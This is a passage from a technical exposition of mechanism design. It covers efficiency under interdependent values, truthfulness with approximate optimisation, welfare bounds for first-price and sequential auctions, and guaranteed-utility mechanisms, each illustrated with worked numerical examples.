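The proof in their 1999 working paper uses calculus. In a truthful mechanism, the slope of a bidder's expected gain with respect to each part of her information equals the probability of the outcome that part concerns, multiplied by that part's weight in her value. The slopes of a smooth function must be consistent with one another, so that the total change between two points is the same along every path. The probabilities under an efficient rule usually don't meet this condition.

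The theorem rules out efficiency even if $b$ is very small, but the loss may then be small too. The government can get truthful reports with a rule that gives the licence to the company with the higher $c+g$. This rule may choose the wrong company, but the loss is at most $b$ times the difference between the two readings. If $b$ is 0.1 and the readings differ by 20, the loss is at most 2.

The result for ex post truthfulness is even more restrictive. Liu reports that Jehiel and several co-authors showed in 2006 that, when information has several parts, the only rules that are generally ex post truthful choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

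### Mezzetti's second round of reports

In these examples, the government calculates Ben's value from what Anna says. If it waits until he has drilled, it can ask him instead. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that this is enough to restore efficiency. His mechanism has three steps:

1. Bidders report their information, and the organiser chooses the outcome that is efficient according to these reports.
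2. Each bidder observes what the outcome is actually worth to her, and reports that amount.
3. The organiser pays each bidder the total that the others reported in the second step, minus an amount she cannot influence.

With 6 units of oil, if Anna is honest, Ben gets the licence, finds that it is worth 12 and reports this, and she receives 12. If she claimed 4 units instead, she would get a licence worth 11. With 4 units, honesty gets her a licence worth 7. If she claimed 6 units instead, Ben would drill and find that the licence is worth 6, and she would receive 6. Her gain always equals actual welfare, so she wants the efficient outcome. The government can charge her a fixed fee of up to 7 without driving her away.

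Bidders must be able to observe their payoffs before the final payments, which may take years in an oil field. A more serious objection is that Ben has no incentive to report truthfully in the second step. His report determines what Anna receives but doesn't affect his own payoff, so he does as well reporting zero or 1,000 as he does reporting 12 honestly. Liu points out that if reporting costs anything, bidders will prefer to drop out at this stage. Ben is also easy to bribe, because every unit he adds to his report gives Anna one more unit.

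### Replies in many-period versions

Some later papers accept the indifference and focus on extending the mechanism to many periods. Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design for Markets with Strategic Resources*, combine the mechanism with the dynamic pivot mechanism. In every period, they replace the other bidders' calculated values with the payoffs these bidders report after the decision. They assume that a bidder lies only if she strictly gains. They also assume that once a bidder leaves, her information no longer affects the others' values, just as a production team's skill doesn't matter to a project it doesn't work on. The second assumption excludes the oil example, since Anna's test result would be relevant to Ben even if her company had never applied for the licence.

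He and Li (2016), in *Efficient dynamic mechanisms with interdependent valuations*, argue that the assumption about observing payoffs is more natural in a long relationship, because by the next period everyone may know how the last decision turned out. They therefore pay each bidder one period late, with interest. If the others gained 9 this period and the discount factor is 0.9, a bidder receives 10 next period. They balance the budget in every period much as the balanced team mechanism does, provided that types are independent and everyone is honest. They too assume that indifferent bidders tell the truth. This assumption is unnecessary if the organiser can observe the payoffs herself, for example by metering the oil.

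Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, instead construct payments that make honesty strictly best in the second step. Their result applies when the organiser selects a group of participants, each selected participant's value depends only on the types of those selected, and everyone else has a value of zero.

They also keep the first reports secret, and say that this is crucial. The oil example suggests why. Suppose the government fined Ben if his reported payoff differed from the one that Anna's report predicted. If she claimed 6 units when there were only 4, Ben would find the licence worth 6 instead of the predicted 12. He would have to report 12 to avoid the fine, and the government would then pay Anna for her lie. Secrecy doesn't help in such a small example, because Ben can infer her report from having won. Honest reports are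 still an equilibrium, since Anna has no reason to lie if she expects Ben to report his true payoff, but that expectation would be optimistic.

Liu uses information that is correlated over time instead of reports about payoffs. Suppose the government will later offer a licence for a neighbouring field, which only Ben will test. The neighbouring field holds the same amount of oil as the first with probability 3/4. The government gives Anna the first licence for free if she reports 4. If she reports 6, Ben gets that licence, and she will receive 16 if he later reports 6 for the neighbouring field.

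If the first field holds 6 units, Anna expects $0.75\times16=12$ from reporting honestly, which is more than the 11 she would get by claiming 4. If it holds 4 units, she gets 7 by reporting honestly and would get only $0.25\times16=4$ on average by claiming 6. Ben also strictly prefers to report honestly, because his report determines whether he gets the second licence for 11.

The method fails if the two fields are unrelated, and it needs large payments if they are only weakly related. Anna's payment must be higher when Ben's report matches hers than when it doesn't. A difference of 8 is enough if the fields match with probability 3/4, but the difference must be at least 200 if that probability is 51%. The licence is never worth more than 12.

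### A lie that helps

The assumption of exact optimisation causes difficulties even when values are private. Suppose Anna wants two items, A and B, and values the pair at 10. Ben wants only A and Carla wants only B, and each values it at 6. Welfare is highest, at 12, if Ben and Carla win. With many items and bidders, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The auctioneer therefore uses a simple rule that repeatedly accepts the highest bid that is still possible. With true bids, Anna wins both items and welfare is 10.

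The auctioneer calculates payments with the VCG formula, but replaces the best allocation in the formula with the one her simple rule chooses. If Ben bids truthfully, he gets nothing and pays nothing. If he claims that A is worth 11 to him, he wins it and Carla wins B. Without Ben, the rule would have given both items to Anna, for a value of 10. With him, the others get a value of 6, so he pays 4. Since A is really worth 6 to him, he gains $6-4=2$, and welfare also rises by 2, from 10 to 12.

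In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) explain why bidders may misreport when the organiser only approximately maximises welfare. If the others are honest, VCG payments tie a bidder's gain to total welfare, whichever rule the organiser uses to choose the outcome. An exact rule already maximises welfare when she bids truthfully, so she can gain by misreporting only if the rule is approximate and her misreport leads it to a better outcome.

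Such lies raise welfare if only one bidder tells them, but several may lie at once. Nisan and Ronen give the example of an auction that mistakenly sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at 2 million dollars, Bob at 1.7 million and Carol at 1 million. With honest bids, Bob wins. Alice can win by bidding less than Bob, and Bob can respond by bidding even less. No bidder has a dominant strategy, and Carol may end up with the item.

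### How much a lone liar can gain

If the organiser's decisions are nearly optimal, a lone liar can gain only a little. This also holds over many periods. Suppose values are private, and each bidder receives the team payments minus an amount $H_i$ that her reports cannot change. Let $W(\theta)$ be the highest expected welfare from current types $\theta$ on, and $V(\theta)$ the expected welfare under the organiser's policy if everyone is honest. The policy is within $e$ of optimal if

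$$W(\theta)-V(\theta)\le e\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

If the others are truthful, bidder $i$'s expected gain equals the expected welfare from the resulting decisions, minus $H_i$. This is $V(\theta)-H_i$ if she is honest. If she follows any plan of lies, it is at most $W(\theta)-H_i$, because no decisions based on the same information can produce more than $W(\theta)$. Hence

$$U_i(\text{lie})-U_i(\text{truth})\;\le\;W(\theta)-V(\theta)\;\le\;e.$$

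If $e$ is zero, this reduces to the earlier proof that exact optimality makes truthful reporting a best reply. The argument covers combinations of lies because it compares truthful reporting with every possible plan.

Suppose the operator in the factory example has simulated too few scenarios and therefore books the slow plant only if the probability $p$ of a quiet day is below 0.57, instead of 0.6. Her mistake is worst at $p=0.57$, where not booking costs 63 and booking costs 60, so $e$ is 3. If $p$ is 0.58 and the manager reports this truthfully, she does not book, and under the two-stage VCG payments the firm loses 2 on average. If he reports 0.5 instead, she books the plant and the firm breaks even. His lie gains the firm 2, less than $e$, and lowers the total cost from 62 to 60.

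The policy has to be nearly optimal from every state, because a policy with a small average loss can still have a large loss in rare states. If a policy is optimal except in one state in a thousand, where it loses 1,000, the average loss is only 1. But a bidder in that state may gain up to 1,000 by lying.

Small errors also add up over time. If each decision falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as if all later decisions were optimal, the total shortfall can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. For $\delta = 0.9$, that is $10\varepsilon$.

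### What a small gain leaves open

The bound limits what a bidder gains by lying, but not how far her report is from the truth. Ben can claim that A is worth 11,000 instead of 11, and his gain is still 2. The earlier limit of $2ne$ on the welfare loss applies only when every reported value is within $e$ of the true one, so it is no help here.

The bound also assumes that the other bidders are honest. Suppose a planning office must decide whether to build a road that would harm each of 100 residents by 1. It can also issue bus passes, which cost nothing and are worth 0.01 to each holder. The office's software always makes the right decision about the road, given the reports, but issues passes only to residents who say they want the road. The only possible mistake is failing to issue some of the 100 passes, so the outcome is always within 1 of the optimum.

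With VCG-style payments, a resident who falsely claims that the road is worth 1 to her gains a pass worth 0.01 if the other 99 residents are honest and so prevent the road. But if all 100 make the same claim, the office builds the road, and welfare is $-99$ instead of 1. This is an equilibrium, because a resident who switches to reporting truthfully loses her pass and still gets the road, and one who exaggerates her opposition enough to stop the road has to compensate the others for what they claim to lose.

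Under other payment rules, a single lie that gains the bidder very little can destroy most of the welfare. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 100 equally likely types of buyer. A seller offers product X for 1 and product Y for 10. Ninety-nine of the types value X at 1 and Y at nothing. The last type values Y at 10 and X at 1.01. She gains nothing by buying Y, but if she claims to be another type and buys X, she gains 0.01. Her lie reduces welfare from 10 to 1.01.

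Conitzer and colleagues also warn that a small gain may be easy to find, particularly for bidders who use the same mechanism repeatedly. But a bidder may not bother to look for a lie that gains her almost nothing. The bound does not show which is more likely.

### Optimising exactly over fewer outcomes

An organiser who cannot find the best of all outcomes may be able to find the best outcome in a smaller set. If she fixes that set before seeing the bids and always finds the best outcome in it, ordinary VCG payments make truthful bidding a dominant strategy again.

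For example, the auctioneer can sell A and B only as a pair and compare what each bidder would pay for both. Nisan and Ronen note that with $n$ bidders and $m$ items, this achieves at least $1/n$ or $1/m$ of the maximum welfare, whichever is larger. With Anna, Ben and Carla, welfare is 10 instead of 12. Without Anna, Ben or Carla gets both items, and welfare is 6 instead of 12.

Nisan and Ronen prove that in auctions of several items with unrestricted valuations, a mechanism with VCG payments can be truthful only if it optimises exactly over some fixed set of outcomes, apart from cases with ties. Unless that set contains an optimal outcome for every possible combination of valuations, the mechanism must sometimes fail to give an item to the only bidder who wants it.

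To see why, suppose a truthful rule chooses an allocation $y$ in one case, but in another case chooses an allocation worse than $y$. Start from the first case and change the bidders' valuations one at a time, so that each bidder wants her share of $y$ far more than anything else. The rule must keep choosing $y$, because otherwise a bidder could gain by reporting her old valuation. Then change the valuations one at a time to those of the second case. By the same reasoning, the rule must still choose $y$, which contradicts the assumption.

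For many cost-minimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest route through a network of privately owned links, a truthful mechanism with VCG payments is either exactly optimal or, in some cases, arbitrarily far from optimal. If the mechanism ever chooses the wrong route, truthfulness forces it to keep choosing a wrong one even as the costs of all links outside the best route rise without limit.

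In a multi-stage mechanism, the organiser can limit the decisions available at each stage and then solve the smaller problem exactly. Suppose the operator never uses the spot market because she finds it too hard to model. If she doesn't book the plant, she must call on the factory however much the cut costs, so her expected cost is $200-180p$. With $p=0.8$, this is 56, compared with 40 if she could also use spot power. The manager still has no reason to lie, but the restriction raises society's expected cost by 16.

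It is not enough for the organiser to choose the best plan from a convenient family, such as plans that follow a simple formula. A bidder's lies may lead to a better sequence of decisions than any plan in the family would produce from honest reports.

### Changing the payments, or letting bidders help

The auctioneer can also keep her simple rule and abandon VCG payments. Parkes describes a way to do this when each bidder wants one particular bundle. Each winner pays the smallest bid with which she would still have won. Under the highest-bid-first rule, Anna wins both items and pays 6. If Ben claims 11, he pays 10 for an item worth 6 to him, so he prefers to be honest. The method requires that a winner would still win if she raised her bid or asked for fewer items.

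Welfare in this example is still only 10. But if the auctioneer ranks bids by value divided by the square root of the number of items requested, welfare is always at least $1/\sqrt m$ of the maximum, where $m$ is the total number of items. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially larger fraction. The payments no longer ensure honesty when bidders are interested in several different bundles.

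Nisan and Ronen propose a *second-chance mechanism* that uses bidders' ability to spot mistakes. Each bidder may submit an appeal with her report, asking the organiser to run the algorithm on altered reports as well. The organiser judges the outcomes by the original reports and chooses the best. Ben can report his true value of 6 and ask the organiser to try 11 as well. Trying 11 gives a reported welfare of 12 instead of 10, so the organiser chooses that outcome. With honest reports, welfare is never lower than under the algorithm alone.

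Truth is still not a dominant strategy, because there may be a useful lie that Ben has not thought of. But if he knows of a lie that might help, he can put it in his appeal and let the organiser test it. The mechanism therefore needs bidders who understand the algorithm well enough to suggest improvements, and enough time to run the algorithm for every appeal.

### Affine maximisers over many periods

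An *affine maximiser* gives bidders different weights and adds a bonus or penalty to certain decisions, and then optimises exactly. Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, extend this idea to Markov decision processes. Bidders report at the start how much they value each decision in each state. The organiser then chooses the policy that maximises

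$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_i w_i\,v_i(s_t,a_t)+b(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the decision, $w_i>0$ bidder $i$'s weight and $b$ the bonus. Bidder $i$ pays the amount by which her presence lowers the rest of this sum, divided by $w_i$. Truth is then a best reply whatever the others report, for the same reason as under VCG payments. Honest bidders are willing to take part on average over the possible sequences of states.

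Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three outcomes and valuations are unrestricted, only affine maximisers can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Curry and colleagues give this as one reason for searching among affine maximisers when an organiser has another goal, such as revenue or finishing a set of tasks quickly. In their experiments, the mechanisms they found did better on such goals than VCG.

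Weights and bonuses can reduce welfare. If Anna has a weight of 1.5 and the other two have a weight of 1, her value of 10 counts as 15, more than the 12 for Ben and Carla together. She wins both items and pays $12/1.5=8$, and welfare is 10 instead of 12. In general, if values are never negative and there are no bonuses, welfare is at least the maximum multiplied by the ratio of the smallest weight to the largest. If all weights are 1 and the total bonus always lies between zero and $B$, the loss is at most $B$.

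Affine maximisers still require exact optimisation, but they can make it easier. A large enough penalty rules a decision out, so an organiser can use penalties to consider only decisions she can compare. Nisan and Ronen show that their result for auctions also applies to affine maximisers, so an approximate affine maximiser generally has the same problem as an approximate VCG mechanism.

### Repairing a mechanism that is nearly truthful

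Conitzer and colleagues start from a mechanism that is already nearly truthful and convert it into one that is exactly Bayesian truthful. They draw a graph for each bidder, with a point for each of her possible types. An arrow leads from one type to another if the first would do at least as well by claiming to be the second. When all types are equally likely, the conversion repeats two steps:

1. If the arrows form a closed loop and at least one type in it strictly gains by lying, each type in the loop gets the outcome and payment of the type it prefers. Revenue stays the same and welfare rises.
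2. If no such loop is left, the organiser lowers the payment of a type that still gains by lying. She lowers the payments of any types that would then want to imitate it by the same amount. If this creates a new loop, she goes back to the first step.

When types are not equally likely, the outcomes in a loop change places only part of the time. In the example with products X and Y, the organiser only has to reduce the price of Y from 10 to 9.99. Expected revenue then falls by 0.0001, and the last type no longer gains by lying.

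The conversion never lowers expected welfare under honest reports. If no bidder could gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average by lying, the conversion costs the seller at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of types summed over all bidders. In the worst cases the loss is of this order. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues with one bidder and 100 types, any conversion that preserves welfare costs the seller at least 49.5 times $\varepsilon$.

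Their theorem covers a single stage, finitely many types and independent bidders, and the organiser must know the type distributions. The welfare in the theorem is the original mechanism's welfare under honest reports, so if that mechanism chooses a poor outcome from true bids, the conversion isn't guaranteed to find a better one. The theorem doesn't apply directly to bidders who learn their types over several stages and can combine their lies.

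### Mechanisms that learn

An organiser who does not know how types change may have to learn the probabilities from experience. Curry and colleagues mention 2022 work by Lyu and co-authors on learning the policy for a VCG-like mechanism, either from stored data or while the mechanism runs.

The argument about a lone liar's gain applies here too. Let $R$ be the total welfare the organiser expects to lose by having to learn the probabilities instead of knowing them from the start. With team payments, no plan of lies can increase a bidder's expected gain by more than $R$ over honest bidding. If $R$ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of days, for example from 10 after 100 days to 100 after 10,000, the most she can gain by lying falls from 0.1 to 0.01 a day.

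This works only if she cannot influence the rest of her payment. To recover the cost of the team payments, the organiser must estimate what the others could have achieved without her. If that estimate uses her past reports, as it might when the operator pools data from similar factories, she can lower her charge by misreporting.

Sellers who learn prices from bids face the same problem. Suppose a lone buyer values an item at 10 every day, and the seller sets tomorrow's minimum price at 80% of today's bid. If today's minimum price is 5, she can bid 5 instead of 10, still win at the same price, and pay 4 tomorrow instead of 8.

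The assumption of private values can fail when the seller is learning about demand. Liu describes a 2009 result by Gershkov and Moldovanu about buyers who arrive one after another and cannot wait. If the seller does not know the distribution of values, he can use each buyer's report to learn about later buyers. Suppose he has one item, and Anna comes today and Ben tomorrow. If Anna values it at 50, the seller should expect Ben to value it at 40 on average. If she values it at 60, this suggests a strong market, and he should expect Ben to value it at 70. It is efficient to sell to Anna if her value is 50, but not if it is 60. No price today can achieve this, for the same reason that no price worked for the oil licence.

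Gershkov and Moldovanu also note that efficiency is possible again if all payments can wait until the last period. The seller could refuse Anna the item today and pay her Ben's value for it tomorrow. She would then expect 70 from waiting if her value is 60, and only 40 if it is 50. But if Ben gets the item for free whatever he reports, he is indifferent about what he reports, like the bidders in Mezzetti's second round.

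## Welfare at equilibria where bids are not truthful

Even when values are private and the organiser optimises exactly, VCG payments allow equilibria in which bidders lie. Suppose an auctioneer sells items A and B. Anna values the pair at 10 and has no use for one item alone. Ben wants only A and Carla wants only B, and each values it at 2. If everyone bids truthfully, Anna wins both items and pays 4, and welfare is 10.

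Now suppose Ben and Carla each bid 10. Their bids total 20, so they win. Without Ben, the highest reported welfare the others could reach is 10. With him, Carla's reported value is also 10, so he appears not to reduce the others' welfare and pays nothing. Carla pays nothing for the same reason, and actual welfare is 4.

The false bids are an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing only their own bid. Ben and Carla already have what they want at a price of zero, and Anna would have to pay 20 for a pair worth 10 to her. The bids are also a successful collusion, since Ben and Carla each gain 2 instead of nothing. But each depends on the other's false bid. If Carla bids her true value of 2, Ben still wins with his bid of 10, but he pays 8 for an item worth 2 to him.

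Refusing implausible bids does not always prevent inefficient equilibria. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives the example of a second-price auction in which one bidder's value is 0 or 2 and the other's is 1 or 3. If the first always reports 0 and the second always reports 3, both reports are possible values and neither bidder can gain by changing. The second bidder always wins, even when the item is worth 1 to him and 2 to the first.

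In the auction of A and B, the usual assumption that nobody bids above their value rules out the bad equilibrium. Ben and Carla can then bid at most 2 each, so Anna can always win the pair for 4 or less. But the assumption concerns how people behave and doesn't follow from equilibrium.

### The welfare fraction

The *welfare fraction* of a mechanism is its equilibrium welfare divided by the highest possible welfare, in the worst case over all equilibria and all distributions $F$ of values:

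$$\inf_{F}\;\inf_{\text{equilibria}}\;\frac{\mathbb E[\text{equilibrium welfare}]}{\mathbb E[\text{highest possible welfare}]}.$$

The price of anarchy is the reciprocal of the welfare fraction, so a welfare fraction of one half is a price of anarchy of 2. Hartline (2026) explains in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that computer scientists prefer a ratio to a difference because multiplying all values by a thousand also multiplies a loss measured in money by a thousand, but leaves the ratio unchanged.

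If bidders may overbid, the VCG mechanism has a welfare fraction of zero. The earlier second-price auction with values of 1 and $B$ has an equilibrium that achieves only $1/B$ of the optimal welfare, and $B$ can be arbitrarily large.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, the item can go to a bidder who does not value it most. Still, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare.

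To prove this, take any equilibrium and let $R$ be the winning bid. Suppose bidder $i$, whose value is $v_i$, bids $v_i/2$ instead. If all her rivals bid less than that, she wins and gains $v_i/2$. Otherwise some rival bids at least $v_i/2$, so $R$ is at least $v_i/2$. In both cases, her gain from bidding $v_i/2$ is at least $v_i/2-R$ and never negative.

Use the first of these limits for the bidder with the highest value, $v_{\max}$, and the second for everyone else. If each bidder's gain is calculated as if she alone had switched, the gains add up to at least $v_{\max}/2-R$. In equilibrium, nobody does better on average by switching, so the bidders' actual gains $u_i$ satisfy

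$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i u_i\Big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[v_{\max}]-\mathbb E[R].$$

Welfare is the bidders' gains plus the seller's revenue $R$. A bidder with a high value can do badly only if the price is high, and then the seller gains, so welfare is at least half of $\mathbb E[v_{\max}]$. The proof holds even if bidders do not know who has the highest value and their values are correlated.

A better alternative bid gives a better bound. Suppose bidder $i$ instead draws a random bid $x$ between zero and $(1-1/e)\,v_i$, with density $1/(v_i-x)$. If her rivals' highest bid is $M$, and $M$ is within this range, her expected gain is

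$$\int_M^{(1-1/e)v_i}\frac{v_i-x}{v_i-x}\,dx=\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)v_i-M.$$

If $M$ is above the range, her gain is zero and this expression is negative, so the lower bound still holds. The rest of the proof is the same, with $1-1/e$ in place of one half, so every equilibrium achieves at least 63% of the highest possible welfare. Hartline credits this argument to Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos.

If the bidders' values are independent, the fraction rises to $1-1/e^2$, or about 86%, which Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu proved is the exact worst case. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) adds a bound for auctions with close competition: if at least two bidders always value the item at no less than $\alpha$ times the expected highest value, the fraction is at least $(1-1/e)+\alpha/e$. For $\alpha=0.5$, that is about 82%.

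These results are for one item. When bidders can bid on packages, a first-price auction can lose almost all of the possible welfare. In an example from Hartline, there are 100 items, and each of 100 small bidders values a different one at 1. Two large bidders each value the whole set at 1. The auctioneer accepts the combination with the highest total bid. If both large bidders bid 1 and the small bidders bid zero, one large bidder wins and welfare is 1 instead of 100. No small bidder can gain by changing her bid alone, because to win she would have to bid more than 1 for an item worth 1 to her.

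The auctioneer can disrupt this equilibrium with the square-root ranking that also improved her simple rule for packages, which divides each bid by the square root of the number of items it covers. A bid of 1 for 100 items then counts as only 0.1, so a small bidder who bids 0.11 gets her item and gains 0.89. With $m$ items, this rule guarantees at least $(1-1/e)/\sqrt m$ of the highest possible welfare, or about 6% with 100 items. The original rule guarantees no more than 1% with 100 items, although it chooses the better allocation when bids are truthful.

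### Selling items one after another

Auction houses usually sell items one at a time. To study how this affects welfare, researchers mostly assume that bidders know one another's values and look for *subgame perfect* equilibria, in which the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible sequence of earlier bids.

In the weekly repair auctions, Anna preferred to let Ben win once so that he would leave. *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis, 2013) shows the same motive when two identical items are sold one after the other in first-price auctions. Anna values each item at 9, and Ben wants only one, which he values at 5. Buying both would cost Anna 5 each and leave her a gain of 8. If she lets Ben have the first, she gets the second for nothing and gains 9, so welfare is 14 instead of 18.

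Ahunbay, Lucier and Vetta (2020) prove in *Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions with No Overbidding* that the welfare fraction is exactly $1-1/e$ when two buyers compete for identical items, each further item is worth no more to a buyer than the one before, and neither buyer bids more than the next item is worth to them. Earlier papers had claimed the same figure for auctions with overbidding, but Ahunbay and colleagues found a flaw in their proofs.

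*Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2011) shows that equilibrium welfare in sequential first-price auctions, with different items and any number of bidders, depends heavily on how many items each bidder wants. If each bidder has use for only one item, every equilibrium in which bidders do not randomise achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare.

Their proof considers the item that a bidder would get in the best allocation. She could follow her equilibrium strategy until that item comes up, buy it by bidding just above its equilibrium price, and then stop. Since this does not pay, what she gets in equilibrium must be worth at least the value of that item minus its price. Adding these inequalities for all bidders gives

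$$\text{highest possible welfare}\;\le\;\text{equilibrium welfare}+\text{sum of all prices}.$$

Bidders don't pay more in total than their items are worth to them, so the prices add up to at most the equilibrium welfare. If bidders randomise, the proof guarantees a quarter of the optimal welfare instead of half.

The argument does not work for a bidder who should get many items. Once she deviates from the equilibrium to buy one of them, her rivals can respond in every later auction. Paes Leme and colleagues show that no constant fraction of the optimal welfare is guaranteed when values are *submodular*, meaning that an extra item never becomes more valuable to a bidder as she acquires more items.

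Feldman and colleagues found that losses of this size occur even if every bidder either wants just one item or has *additive* values, meaning that an item's worth to her does not depend on what else she has. In their construction, two dealers each value every one of $k$ chairs at about 1. The auctioneer ends the sale with two paintings, each worth 10 to a different dealer. A collector who wants a single item values either painting, or a vase offered just before them, at slightly less than 10.

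If the collector buys the vase, each dealer gets a painting for free and gains 10. Otherwise the collector bids for the paintings and the dealers gain almost nothing. A rival will outbid the collector for the vase unless that rival has already bought a chair. Feldman and colleagues set up a chain of small bidders so that the collector wins the vase only if each chair goes to a particular small bidder, who values it at almost nothing. The dealers therefore don't bid on any chair.

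If one dealer buys a chair, the chain breaks and neither dealer can expect to profit from the paintings. They then compete for every remaining chair, so they make no profit on those either. A dealer who breaks the chain can therefore gain about 1 from a single chair, but she loses nearly 10. Equilibrium welfare is at most 31, while the best allocation yields about $k+30$. Equilibrium welfare is therefore at most about 24% of the best possible with 100 chairs, and about 3% with 1,000.

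This equilibrium survives when bidders repeatedly discard strategies that are never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse, so it does not depend on foolish bids. If the auctioneer sold everything at once, however, a dealer could outbid the others for all the chairs before anyone could respond. With bidders like these, simultaneous first-price auctions guarantee a constant fraction of the highest possible welfare.

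Some sequential auctions lose no welfare at equilibrium. Paes Leme and colleagues study a company that needs to connect a set of towns and buys the links in a series of first-price auctions. Suppose there are three towns, and each pair can be linked by a different contractor, at costs of 3, 5 and 8. Any two links connect all three towns. In the first auction, the company picks a town and buys one of the two links that reach it. In the second, it buys a link to the remaining town. In equilibrium, the contractors with costs of 3 and 5 win and are paid 8 each, as they would be under VCG. The result holds for any such network if each contractor can build only one link and every auction has at least two bidders.

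### A sequence of second-price auctions

Sequential second-price auctions can have equilibria with low welfare even when all bidders have additive values, meaning that a bidder's value for one item doesn't depend on which others they win. In an example based on Paes Leme and colleagues' construction, an auctioneer sells 100 chairs, then a table and then a lamp. The bidders' values are as follows.

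| | Each chair | Table | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Ben | 9,999 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Carla | 100 | 9,999 | 0 |

The best allocation gives Ben the table and Anna everything else, for a welfare of 1,020,000. This is the outcome if everyone always bids truthfully, but Anna then gains only 1 on each item she wins, and Ben gains only 1 on the table.

In another equilibrium, which Anna and Ben much prefer, Carla bids 100 for every chair while the others bid zero. Ben then bids 10,000 for the table and Anna bids 10,000 for the lamp, again with no competition. If anyone departs from this plan, everyone bids truthfully from then on. Carla gets all the chairs, Ben gets the table and Anna gets the lamp, and nobody pays anything. Welfare is $100\times100+10{,}000+10{,}000=30{,}000$, or 3% of the maximum.

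Anna gains 10,000 under this plan. If she buys the first chair instead, she pays 100 and gains 9,900. Truthful bidding then gives her a gain of 1 on each of the other 99 chairs and on the lamp, so her total is again 10,000 and she has no reason to deviate. If Ben bought the first chair, he would gain 9,899 on it and 1 on the table, which is less than the 10,000 he gains under the plan. Carla could take the table only by paying 10,000 for something worth 9,999 to her. The threat to bid truthfully is credible because truthful bidding is an equilibrium of the remaining auctions.

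With more chairs, the fraction can be made arbitrarily small. Suppose there are $t$ chairs, each worth 1 to Anna, $1-\varepsilon$ to Ben and $\delta$ to Carla, and the other values in the table shrink in the same way. The plan is an equilibrium as long as $t\varepsilon\le\delta$. With $\delta=1/t$ and $\varepsilon=1/t^2$, its welfare is 3 for every $t$, while the maximum is $t+2$.

Nobody bids above their value in this equilibrium, so the usual assumption against overbidding does not exclude it. The equilibrium depends on the second-price rule, which lets Ben deter Carla by bidding 10,000 and still pay nothing. In a first-price auction, he would have to pay his bid, and Carla would outbid him at any price below 9,999. Anna and Ben would then have no reward for leaving the chairs alone. Paes Leme and colleagues show that sequential first-price auctions always produce the best allocation when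 values are additive.

Paes Leme and colleagues also construct a sequence of second-price auctions in which each bidder wants only one item, and welfare can again be an arbitrarily small fraction of the maximum. The equilibrium survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies, so low welfare does not depend on plans that may look fragile, such as Carla's bid of zero for a table worth 9,999 to her.

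### Floors that hold against any coalition

The first-price bounds are based on what a bidder could gain by switching strategies while her rivals keep to theirs. *Guaranteed-utility mechanisms* go further by giving every participant a strategy that guarantees her a minimum expected gain, whatever the others do. Csóka's repair of the balanced team mechanism is one example, and he and several co-authors have since developed the idea.

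Let $C_i$ be the floor for participant $i$. Csóka requires that

$$\mathbb E\big[U_i(\text{truth},s_{-i})\big]\ge C_i\quad\text{for all strategies }s_{-i}\text{ of the others},$$

and that the floors add up to the highest possible welfare. In equilibrium, nobody accepts less than her floor, because she could always switch to the truth. If the budget balances, the participants' gains add up to welfare. Welfare in *every* equilibrium is therefore at least the sum of the floors, which is the maximum.

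Csóka illustrates this with a project that affects three people. The project is worth either 10 or −6 to each of them, with equal probabilities. Going ahead is efficient if at least two of them gain. This happens half the time, and expected welfare is $\frac38\times14+\frac18\times30=9$, or 3 each.

As in Csóka's repair, anyone who gains from a report pays the reporter, and the reporter compensates anyone who loses. Suppose the organiser processes a report of −6 from Anna, then −6 from Ben, then 10 from Carla. Anna's report lowers the others' expected gains from 3 to 2.5, so she pays each of them 0.5. Ben's report ends the project. Anna avoids an expected loss of 1.5, so she pays Ben 1.5. Carla loses an expected gain of 2.5, so Ben pays her 2.5. Carla's report changes nothing. Overall, Anna pays 2.5, Ben pays 0.5 and Carla receives 3.

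On average over all possible orders, Anna and Ben each pay 3 and Carla receives 6. If instead two people report 10 and one reports −6, the first two each pay 1 to the third. If all reports are the same, nobody pays. The table shows what an honest participant gains, including payments.

| The others report | Gain if her value is −6 | Gain if her value is 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | −4 | 10 | 3 |
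| 10 and −6 | −3 | 9 | 3 |
| −6 and −6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The average is 3 whatever the others report. Under the expected-externality mechanism, the averages would be 1, 5 and 1, so an honest participant can expect 3 only if the others are honest too.

As with Blue and Red, the floors make collusion unprofitable. Suppose the project is worth −6 to Anna, 10 to Ben and −6 to Carla, who is honest. If Anna and Ben both report 10, the project goes ahead and welfare is −2 instead of zero. Anna and Ben's combined gain rises from 1 to 6 under the expected-externality mechanism, at Carla's expense, but falls from 3 to 2 under the guaranteed-utility payments.

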